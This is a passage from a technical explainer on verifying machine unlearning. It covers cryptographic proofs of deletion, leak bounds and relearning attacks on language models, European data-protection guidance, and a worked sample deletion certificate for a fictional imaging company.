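2. The provider gives each record a unique identifier and keeps two lists of hashed records, one for training data and one for deleted data. After training, it publishes hashes of the model, of the training state and of both lists. It adds a proof that the agreed function produced this model from the listed data.
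3. A user asks for the deletion of a record.
4. The provider moves the record's hash to the deleted list, runs the unlearning function and publishes new hashes. A proof of the update shows that it did exactly this, starting from the state it had committed to before.
5. The provider shows the user that the record's hash is on the deleted list. The protocol does not allow a record to be on both lists, so this also proves that the record is not on the training list.
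6. The user checks both proofs against the old and new hashes.

The user or an auditor also has to check later updates, because the provider could otherwise add the record again. Whenever the provider adds data, it must prove that none of the new records is on the deleted list. Eisenhofer and colleagues show that if the hash function and the proof system are secure, a provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of proving a deletion and then getting the same record back into the training data.

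They measured the costs on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. Each model in this table trained for three passes on 100 records with ten features:

| What the provider proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training, linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Training, neural network with two hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Training, neural network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
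| Deleting 10 records from the linear regression by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| The same deletion by subtracting the records' stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| The same deletion by training to do worse on the records | 53 s | 20 s |

An ordinary laptop can train this regression model in well under a second, so checking the proof takes far longer than repeating the training. The proof lets the user check the work without seeing other people's records. Another version of the proof system cuts the checking time to about a second, after a one-time preparation of eight minutes, but increases the time needed to prove training to about 34 minutes.

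Proving time grew in proportion to the amount of data. The largest real dataset that Eisenhofer and colleagues tried had 554 records with six features, and the proof took almost 14 minutes. They did not try to optimise the proof system, and they expect general advances in such systems to help. Weng and colleagues chose a hardware-based method partly because such proofs need so many computing resources. They cite a proof system that needed 86 gigabytes of memory for a single multiplication of 512-by-512 matrices, which is a small operation for a modern network.

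### Who chooses the batches?

A proof of correct computation doesn't stop a provider from choosing convenient batches. In the example with one weight, the provider can compute a step on {2, 2} and prove that it did. Thudi and colleagues recognised this when they recommended verifiable computation, and also suggested controls on where the training data come from.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prevents the provider from choosing which records go into each batch. It selects batches with a *verifiable random function*, which turns an input and a secret key into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. With 256 records and batches of ten, a provider that chooses freely can search about 270 million billion possible batches for a good imitation. The random function limits it to the 26 batches that make up one pass through the data.

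Wang and colleagues do not prove that the remaining chance of a close imitation is negligible. The method also requires someone to fix the key and the inputs in advance, because a provider that could try many inputs and keep the best result would regain much of its control over the outcome.

They say that neither of the two earlier systems solves the forging problem, although Weng and colleagues present theirs as a defence against it. They also say that the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues can only train on the whole dataset at each step, but Eisenhofer and colleagues used batches of one record in their experiments. The protocol's training function is deterministic, and any random seed can be part of the agreed settings. The provider's freedom therefore depends on who picks the seed and who decides the order of the records.

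Wang and colleagues also simplify the record-keeping by having the provider commit to the dataset once and attach a hidden bit to every record, 1 if the record stays and 0 if it has been deleted. Training multiplies each record's contribution by its bit. For the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the bits 1, 1 and 0 give an average of (1 + 2 + 0)/2 = 1.5, the same as retraining without the 9. The protocol combines each new set of bits with the previous set so a 0 can never become a 1. Bits for individual features can remove part of a record, such as the pixels that show a face.

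These bits added less than 2% to the size of the computation. Proving one training step on 50 records took 0.37 seconds for a linear regression with four features, and 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. Checking took 0.2 seconds, and the proof was 192 bytes long, however many steps it covered. But proving time grows with the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours even for this tiny network. This proof system also needs a setup that users can trust.

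### What a valid proof leaves open

If the cryptography is sound, a valid proof from the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues establishes that the agreed unlearning function produced the committed model from the previous committed state. It also establishes that the record with the given identifier is not on the committed training list, but a patient who wants to be forgotten needs more than these two facts.

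The company could prove the deletion on one model and serve another. Preventing this requires a signature or proof with every answer that ties it to the committed model, as in the design of Weng and colleagues. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave proving predictions to separate work. Occasional test queries are not enough if the company can recognise them, because it could use the new model for those queries and the old one for all others.

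The company could also keep the X-ray, or the old weights, on another disk, and a proof that a computation took place cannot rule that out. Weng and colleagues explicitly exclude copies from their guarantee, and Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate and difficult problem.

Duplicates are also a problem here, because the proof concerns a record's identifier and not its content. A malicious provider could create a fake user and upload the deleted X-ray again. A public log of all additions could reveal the match, but Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an honest user might have the same or similar data.

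Wang and colleagues also propose requiring the provider to prove whether any record in a batch has nearly the same gradient as the deleted one. For a batch of 50 records, this proof took 0.62 seconds. They leave open what should happen when there is a match. Requiring the provider to delete the matching record could violate the rights of the person who supplied it, and malicious users could exploit the requirement to remove other people's data.

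A provider that trained its model before adopting the protocol has no proof linking that model to a committed dataset. It can retrain under the protocol, with the overhead described above. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that where users trust the original training, the provider could prove only the deletions. The proofs would then take less computation, but users would have to trust the provider's original list of records.

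Even a flawless proof that the provider ran an unlearning function doesn't show that the function removes a record's influence. *Amnesiac unlearning*, the method in the table that subtracts stored updates, can leave some of that influence behind. Suppose each training step of the earlier one-weight model uses one number and moves the weight halfway towards it. Starting from 0, a 9 moves the weight to 4.5, and a 1 then moves it to 2.75. To delete the 9, the provider subtracts its update of 4.5 and gets −1.75, but training on the 1 alone would have given 0.5. The step for the 1 started from 4.5, so its stored update depends on the 9, and anyone who knows the method and the other number can calculate the 9 from the result.

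This subtraction would pass every check in the protocol. The provider could even prove that the 9 is not on the training list, because the protocol takes a record off that list once the agreed unlearning function has run. Providers also have a reason to prefer such heuristics, which can be much faster to prove than retraining. In the table, proving that the model was trained to do worse on ten records took less than a fifth of the time needed to prove retraining. *ZK-APEX* calls proofs of full retraining impractical and uses approximate unlearning instead.

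For an approximate method, a proof of execution has to be combined with a theorem about the algorithm, such as the one for noisy fine-tuning. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the public settings may include the random seed, and anyone who knows the seed can recompute the noise and subtract it. The provider would have to commit to the seed without revealing it. The provider also must not be able to choose the seed, since it could try many and keep the one whose noise best preserves what the model learned from the deleted data.

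## Bounding what can be extracted from a language model

The guarantees described so far compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. Large language models are trained to continue text from much of the public web, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes retraining at this scale as often prohibitively expensive. It also notes that schemes which retrain only part of a model work only if developers planned for them before training.

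A patient's X-ray is one file, but what must be removed from a language model, such as a fact about a public figure, the plot of a novel or a skill, may be spread over thousands of documents, and nobody has a complete list of them. If the forget set contains three articles about someone and the retain set contains 300 more, a model retrained perfectly on the retain set will still have learned who that person is. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* therefore defines a separate goal for concepts. The unlearned model should be close to a model trained without any example of the concept, including examples missing from the forget set. The paper concedes that identifying all those examples may be impossible in practice.

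Without a reference model, most testers check whether the language model still produces the content. They count an attack as successful if the model gives the supposedly forgotten answer, regardless of whether the content was in the training set.

### Removing a record and suppressing an answer

Removing the influence of records from a model doesn't necessarily suppress an answer, or vice versa. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a phone number. If a developer deletes every document that contains the number and retrains the model, the model may still generate it, because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. Conversely, a filter that blocks the number in the model's answers doesn't change the weights.

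Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for closeness to a retrained model, and that low scores on questions about the forget set are no evidence of that closeness. A model that refuses every question scores zero, while a retrained model would attempt an answer and sometimes be partly right. A model may also fail on the exact problems from an unauthorised set of mathematical solutions but keep the general reasoning skill it learned from them.

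Two of four common benchmarks include a retrained model as a reference: TOFU, which uses invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news articles and books. RWKU, which covers real-world facts, and WMDP, which asks multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, have no such reference, so they measure suppression.

### Many answers instead of one

A language model assigns a probability to every next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so gives the same answer every time. Systems in public use commonly draw each token at random according to the probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

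Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* how much greedy decoding can miss. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and checked whether it would produce the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right but missed the next one, because the correct token was only the second most probable. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50.

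If one answer leaks the text with probability p, at least one of n independent answers leaks it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 16.2% chance of producing the passage, a user has a 95% chance of getting it within 17 attempts. A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate the per-attempt chance, p, without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. But this calculation covers only one exact string, and a model can state the same fact in many ways.

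For facts, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose to sample and count:

1. Fix a question and the sampling settings.
2. Draw many answers independently.
3. Label each answer as a leak or not, for instance by checking for a keyword.
4. Calculate the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability that the next answer leaks.

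They tried this on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had altered to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers, which show that the model still had it. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10%. A high upper limit alone doesn't prove a leak, because 28 answers with no leaks also give a limit just above 10%.

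### No leaks in 1,000 answers

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers to one question and finds no leak. The 95% upper limit on the probability that an answer leaks, p, solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives about 0.3%. By the same equation, a model with a leak probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of leaking at least once in 1,000 answers. Finding no leak in a test of this size therefore can't rule out a model that would probably leak if someone repeated the test.

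| Answers without a leak | 95% upper limit per answer | Chance of a leak in 100 more answers, at that limit | Expected leaks in a million answers, at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.3% | 30 |

Unlike the audits of ε, this test needs only one model and no retraining, and it gives an upper limit instead of a lower one. It can do so because the limit covers only random variation in the answers to a single prompt, rather than every attack, as (ε, δ)-unlearning does.

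Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they bound leakage only for fixed inputs. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model that appears to have forgotten something under standard tests may still reveal it when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. Testing more questions helps, but the result still covers only the wordings tested, and the limits become looser. To be 95% confident that the limits for 400 questions all hold at once, each limit after 1,000 clean answers has to rise from 0.3% to about 0.9%.

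*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted output, fits a line to the ten highest values on a logarithmic scale, and extends the line to the much larger number of prompts expected in real use. The forecast assumes that the rarest prompts continue the same trend, and it depends heavily on which ten prompts happened to score highest.

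Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. In *Leak@k* (2025), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues varied two of them on TOFU: temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. Drawing more answers hardly increased leakage when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but increased it quickly when top-p was 1. A limit measured at 0.2 is therefore weak evidence about leakage from a service that lets users set top-p to 1.

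The limit covers only the leaks that the detector catches. A keyword check misses a paraphrase, and on WMDP a model can pick the wrong option while revealing the hazardous knowledge in its explanation. Scholten and colleagues also give a limit for graded scores, such as the share of the correct answer that appears in a response. This limit holds for all cut-off scores at once, but after 1,000 answers with no leakage it is 3.9%, about 13 times the limit for a yes-or-no detector.

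### When the retrained model leaks as well

Reisizadeh and colleagues also measured how leakage grows with repeated questions. They drew 200 answers to each TOFU question and estimated how often at least one of k answers would contain the correct information. These are results for a model with about a billion parameters (weights), with temperature and top-p both at 1:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
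|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

NPO trains the model with the correct answers as negative examples, and BLUR-NPO is a later variant. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly questions the model during unlearning, adds any leaked answers to the forget set and unlearns again.

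The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it gives correct information about them for 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. It does this by guessing, since enough guesses at an invented author's field of study will eventually include the right one. So a leak by this measure isn't always a sign of memory. RULE is by far the best of these methods at suppressing answers, but it is further from the retrained model than NPO is.

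The averages also hide large differences between questions. If every question had the same 21% chance of a leak after NPO, eight answers to a question would include at least one leak 84% of the time. The measured figure is 48%, so some questions must leak easily and others hardly at all. RULE's advantage is also smaller on the news articles in MUSE, where its leakage score after 16 answers was 0.50, compared with 0.54 for BLUR-NPO.

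### Recovering facts by training on other facts

A model can stop giving an answer and still store it. To find out how often this happens, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that doesn't require comparison with a retrained model. Information about a fact is gone if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance, if the fact had been different. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, as it was, or in 1949.

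Their test uses facts that can't be deduced from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned five groups of 157 facts each from Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. Since those four groups contain no information about the fifth, any improvement that better guessing doesn't explain must come from knowledge still in the weights.

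The *recovery rate* is the model's accuracy on the fifth group after this fine-tuning, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in the original training, it was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, at settings that only slightly reduced accuracy on other tasks. One of the methods was RMU, which pushes the network's internal activations on the forget data in a random direction.

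Results differed for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to what guessing would give. A model that had never seen the birthdays answered 31% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, which would be a recovery rate of about 32% if the original model scored 98%. In TOFU, models also learn about invented authors through fine-tuning, so good results on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from the original training.

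A low recovery rate doesn't prove that an unlearning method removed the facts. Deeb and Roger point out that their attack might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

More recent tests still find rapid recovery. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that forgotten content from the news articles in MUSE re-emerged after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests three versions of the attack and shows that recovery depends on the fine-tuning data. A model can look robust when the attacker fine-tunes it only on retain data, yet return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also has forget data.

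### The same outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain what it learned from data even when its outputs nearly match those of a model that never saw the data. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on texts in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

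A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from its old weights. This supports Xu and colleagues' warning about unlearning that matches only the outputs.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted knowledge, then partly overwrite the weights with noise, and finally train the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. At its strongest setting, this method made the knowledge as slow to relearn as it is after retraining on perfectly filtered data. It took 60–80% as much computation as retraining, so it avoids only 20–40% of that computation. Developers who already train smaller models to imitate larger ones could get much of the benefit by applying unlearning to the larger model first.

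Other methods change what the weights contain. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines the unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters during training so that the developer can erase them later. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) works on finished models. It argues that models relearn quickly because existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant directions in a network's internal representations, and fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Its method also changes minor directions, where the effect largely survives fine-tuning.

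### How much training does it take to relearn?

The models most resistant to fine-tuning never learned the material properly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering documents about hazardous biology out of the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training.

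Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filter out the most medical documents, which contain 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at a sample of the removed text. They count how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needs for fine-tuning before the model predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does:

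| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage of suppression during training grows with model size, while unlearning afterwards adds little at either size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the larger model's original training tokens. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks.

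Filtering seems to fail here after 0.10 million tokens, although the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 300 million. The two studies test for recovery differently, and a token count means little without knowing the test. Glarou and Jaggi measure how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can probably improve at this quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues test whether a model can answer questions about specific facts.

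Slow relearning also differs from forgetting. The suppressed model needs 20 times as many tokens to learn the topic as a model trained on the same filtered data without suppression, which never saw the removed documents. A developer may want this for dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't help with a deletion request, because the developer has to choose the topic before training begins.

### Access through an interface

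A bound on how often a model outputs certain content is most useful when people can reach the model only through its provider's interface, because the provider can then fix the sampling settings, filter the answers and restrict the number of queries. If the harm comes from someone reading the content, the bound addresses that harm directly, whatever the weights contain. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues suggest setting the query limit low enough that an attacker is unlikely to extract the text. If each query has at most a 0.003% chance of leaking the text, a user who asks 100 times has at most a 0.3% chance of seeing it. But if 10,000 users each ask 100 times, the provider should expect up to 30 leaks, and one attacker may control many accounts.

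*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a system that can behave as if it has forgotten data that its weights still hold. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, drafts every answer. The system compares how probable the draft is under the original model and under an unlearned one. If the draft is much more probable under the original, the system discards it and tries again without the words that caused the problem. In the paper's tests, leakage and forgetting scores came close to those of a retrained model. A valid bound on leakage could therefore apply to this system even though the original model is still running behind the interface.

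Small changes to the interface can invalidate the limit. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearned information can be recovered, without further training, from a model's *logits*, the raw scores behind its token probabilities. A provider that reveals these scores gives users more information to exploit than text alone. Adding a search tool can also weaken the limit, because the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use hazardous information when it was in their context. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the model exposes it to relearning even if the weights stay private.

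### Released weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, these controls no longer apply. Anyone can change the sampling settings, remove the filters, examine the internal activations or continue the training. Some people will undo the protection accidentally. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective. The same fine-tuning did not affect their filtered models.

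The developer also can't recall earlier versions of the model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that with language models too, comparing the old version with the new one helps an attacker extract deleted text, even after exact unlearning.

For released weights, a limit on leaks per answer applies only if nobody modifies the model. Relearning tests are more informative, but they don't come with a corresponding guarantee. When the prompt and settings are fixed, sampling more answers brings the Clopper–Pearson limit closer to the true leak probability. A relearning test shows only how much training the best attack so far has needed. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the learning rate and schedule to help their attacker, but their 2.09 million tokens are still only an upper limit on the effort required, since a better attack could need far fewer. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) recommends combining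 tests of outputs with examinations of a model's internal state, but warns against treating those examinations as certificates of deletion.

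## Choosing a threshold and wording the certificate

A provider that has a proof, attack results or a signed log must still decide whether the evidence is good enough and explain the result to the person who asked for the deletion. European law gives some guidance on both but sets no numerical threshold.

### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people a right to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must carry out the erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that the right is not absolute. It applies on six grounds, such as withdrawn consent,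 and has five exceptions, such as freedom of expression. Under the duty of accountability in Article 5(2), the controller must comply and be able to demonstrate that it does. The hospital's patient therefore doesn't have to prove that the X-rays still influence the model.

Neither article mentions trained models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses when a model contains personal data. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone can extract the person's data directly from the model, and that someone can obtain them through queries, intentionally or not.

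The relevant attacks use means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model. This likelihood depends on the time and money required, the available technology, and what else the attacker can find out. A public model may therefore need stronger tests than one that only employees can access. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

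A certificate for one deletion can't show that a model is anonymous, because the standard for anonymity covers everyone in the training data. It may not even show that the model is anonymous for the person whose data was deleted. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, cont ​ain a test much like the comparison with a retrained model. The tester tries to infer something about a person from two versions of the output, one produced from all the data and one produced without that person's records. If the inference works equally well with both, it draws on the population rather than the person's data.

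But the second version is trained without *any* data relating to the person, whereas a retrained model is trained on everything except the forget set. If a copy of the X-ray remains in the retain set, an unlearned model can match the retrained one perfectly and still fail the EDPB's comparison.

The EDPB says this draft does not interpret legal provisions that require the erasure of original data, so it leaves open whether a provider can satisfy Article 17 by anonymising someone's data. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that it can, because anonymised data are no longer personal, and concludes that the law requires less than removing a record's influence. Whether the data are actually anonymous still needs checking. When 32 authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests, several found controllers that relied on anonymisation but had only masked part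 of the data or replaced names with codes. The EDPB says this does not meet the requirements for deletion.

### No authority has set a number

No authority appears to have accepted a numerical limit on attack success, or a value of ε, as proof that a provider has erased someone's data from a model. The EDPB has explained that an "insignificant" probability need not be zero, but has not said how low it must be. In its 2024 opinion, it mentions unlearning only as a possible safeguard, for example when someone reports that a model is reproducing their data.

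The EDPB (2026) comes closest to addressing unlearning directly in a separate draft on web scraping, where it writes that personal data cannot currently be deleted easily from a trained model. It suggests that for especially sensitive data, such as health records, unlearning may become an alternative to output filters or retraining if algorithms "can guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". It doesn't say whether an (ε, δ) guarantee would be enough.

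National practice doesn't fill the gap. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for many large technology companies, looked at about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025. William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026) notes that the Commission doesn't confirm GDPR compliance or approve technical safeguards. In India, the Delhi High Court ruled in May 2026 that people may ask for personal information in online court records to be removed or masked. Lawyers interviewed in Mishra's *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (2026) doubted that AI models can forget completely and recommended preventing disclosure instead.

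If a provider trained a model on personal data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. The EDPB adds that authorities may consider whether a measure such as retraining would be enough.

In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) criticise the anonymisation draft for calling for tests without explaining how to design or validate them. They want providers to treat an attack as a measuring instrument and to report its detection limit, the smallest leak it can reliably find. In their example, a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 should produce about one flag by chance when applied to 1,000 training records.

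Three or more flags would appear by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 2% of the time, so a tester needs four for significance at the 5% level. Suppose the model fully exposes three people and the test always flags them. No one else will be flagged 37% of the time, and the tester will then report no significant leak. The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every individual, and such a report is weak evidence that this holds for any particular person.

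### Choosing ε from what an attacker already believes

In the anonymisation draft, the EDPB describes inference in terms of what someone believes before seeing the output (the *prior*) and after seeing it (the *posterior*). An inference counts against anonymity if it leads to a significantly different belief, one that could change how somebody acts. This test gives a way to choose ε, because ε limits how much a belief can change.

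Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's record was in the data before a deletion. The odds are 1 to 99. The insurer then examines the unlearned model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, whatever the insurer finds is at most e¹ = 2.718 times as likely if the record was there and the provider unlearned it as it is under the retraining reference. The odds can therefore rise to at most 2.718 to 99, which is a probability of 2.718/101.718, or about 2.7%. In general, for a prior belief p,

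posterior ≤ e^ε · p / (1 − p + e^ε · p).

| Prior belief | Highest posterior, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 16.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 69.1% | more than 99.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 95.3% | more than 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the insurer would see the reference model if the person had never been in the data. If the insurer would instead see a model that had unlearned somebody else, the limit rises from e to e², for the same reason as in the game of Tu and colleagues, and the ceiling for a 1% prior rises to 6.9%. Some proofs avoid the extra factor of e by comparing the two unlearned models directly.

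A provider can also start from the highest posterior q that it is willing to allow:

ε = ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))].

To keep a 10% belief from rising above 20%, for example, ε must be no more than ln 2.25, or 0.81.

Choosing the prior is the hard part. The EDPB lists people who might try to identify someone, including rogue employees, journalists, neighbours, partners and intelligence agencies. A stranger's prior may be 1%, but a colleague who knows that the patient had an X-ray at this hospital may have a prior of 50%. With ε = 1, the colleague's belief can rise to 73%. Deciding whether that is a "significantly different" belief takes judgement. For a sensitive dataset, it seems better to plan for the colleague.

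### Choosing δ from the number of people and the harm

The ceilings above hold only for δ = 0. When δ > 0, an attacker may, with probability up to δ, see evidence that would be impossible under the reference, which would make them certain regardless of their prior.

If 10,000 people each have a separate deletion with δ = 0.00001, the expected number who are exposed in this way is at most 0.1. With δ = 0.001 it is up to 10, and with δ = 0.1 it is up to 1,000. A provider can divide the number of exposures it could accept by the number of people and use the result as an upper limit on δ. If it deletes all 10,000 people's data in one batch, a single δ may cover the whole batch. The maximum expected number is then the same, but one failure could expose everyone.

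The acceptable number of exposures depends on how much each would harm the person, and being identified in an addiction clinic's dataset is much worse than being identified in a national census. The EDPB's factors for deciding which means are reasonably likely to be used cover the attacker's effort and opportunities but not the severity of the harm. A provider that follows only those factors might choose the same δ for both datasets, when it should choose a much smaller one for the clinic.

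### Choosing α where false alarms are rare

When the evidence is an attack rather than a proof, the threshold is α, and average accuracy is a poor measure to apply it to. Suppose the insurer tests 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom had their data unlearned. An attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 100 of them and wrongly flags 99 others. The insurer's belief that a flagged person's data was unlearned rises from 1% to about 50%, even though the attack's balanced accuracy is only 55%.

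Under a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack with the same false positive rate could correctly flag at most about 2.7 of the 1,000 people on average, alongside the 99 false alarms. If it reached that maximum, someone it flagged would have a 2.7% chance of having been in the data, the same figure as before.

The EDPB's reasoning also favours a threshold at a low false positive rate. In an example in its anonymisation draft, somebody infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful inference, but it does count a technique that identifies a single person with enough confidence, even if it fails on everybody else. So α should limit the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate, such as 0.1%, with a confidence limit that allows for the number of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack's false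 positive rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials on reference models, even if the attack raises no false alarms.

### A sample certificate

Suppose a fictional company, Corvane Imaging, removes one patient's X-rays from a diagnostic model called ChestReader. The model's lower layers were trained on public photographs, and Corvane trained only the last layers on patient data. This makes noisy fine-tuning and repeated tests practical.

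| Line | Wording |
|---|---|
| Data | The 14 chest X-rays in request 118, identified by the attached list of file hashes |
| Model version | ChestReader 3.1, in the weights file whose hash is attached, released on 16 November 2026 |
| Reference | ChestReader with its last layers retrained without the 14 X-rays, then put through the same noisy fine-tuning |
| Proof used | The theorem for noisy fine-tuning, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Any test that flags 0.1% of reference models flags at most 0.273% of unlearned models |
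| Attack tried | U-LiRA, fitted to the 14 X-rays on separate models. It flagged 13 of 10,000 unlearned models and 11 of 10,000 reference models |
| Execution | An enclave ran the agreed program on 12 November 2026 and signed the hashes of the program, the data and the resulting weights |
| Access assumed | The attacker can read every weight of version 3.1 and knows all the other training data, but has no earlier version, checkpoint or random seed |
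| Confidence | 95% that this attack flags at most 0.21% of unlearned models. The proof has no confidence level |
| Assumptions | The list contains every image of the patient in the training data. The public photographs include none. The code matches the theorem. The deletion requests did not depend on earlier models' outputs. The enclave's key is secure |
| Void if | Another copy turns up; Corvane trains the model on the patient's data again; an earlier version, checkpoint or seed becomes available to an attacker; or somebody finds a flaw in the proof, code or enclave |
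| Not covered | Files in storage and backups, earlier versions, other products, and other people's privacy |

The **data** line names files rather than "the patient's data" because the unlearning program received only a list of files. The **model version** line lets a customer check, by comparing hashes, whether the certificate applies to the file they are using. A customer who can reach the model only through an interface would also need signed answers.

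Without the **reference**, the values of ε and δ would be ambiguous. Here the reference model has also gone through noisy fine-tuning, so the certificate guarantees that the patient's X-rays made little difference to ChestReader 3.1, but not that the model resembles an ordinary retrained one. The proof covers any two starting models within its limit, so the bound on how far an attacker's belief can rise also holds if the alternative is that Corvane unlearned somebody else.

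The **proof** and the **attack** have separate lines because they support different claims. Brännvall and colleagues call them formal and empirical evidence. The proof covers every test, and the second sentence of its line converts ε and δ into rates that a reader can check: 2.718 × 0.1% + 0.001% = 0.273%. The attack also checks the code, since a serious bug might have produced many more flags.

Testing the attack on this patient's X-rays means keeping them until the test is over, although Article 17 calls for erasure without undue delay. Brännvall and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat the comparison once the original data are gone. Corvane should therefore finish the test quickly, keep the scores, and record when it destroyed the images. The proof has a practical advantage because it doesn't require further experiments on the X-rays.

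The **execution** line connects the theorem to this particular file. The **access assumed** line excludes earlier versions, which is a serious limitation. If hospitals already have ChestReader 3.0, the access assumption is false, and Corvane can't issue this certificate without a further guarantee that covers both versions.

The 95% in the **confidence** line applies to the 10,000 trials, not to whether the model has forgotten the patient. The proof depends instead on the **assumptions**, and the first is probably the weakest because it relies on a search for copies that may have missed some. Corvane should attach a description of that search, which Brännvall and colleagues would class as indirect evidence.

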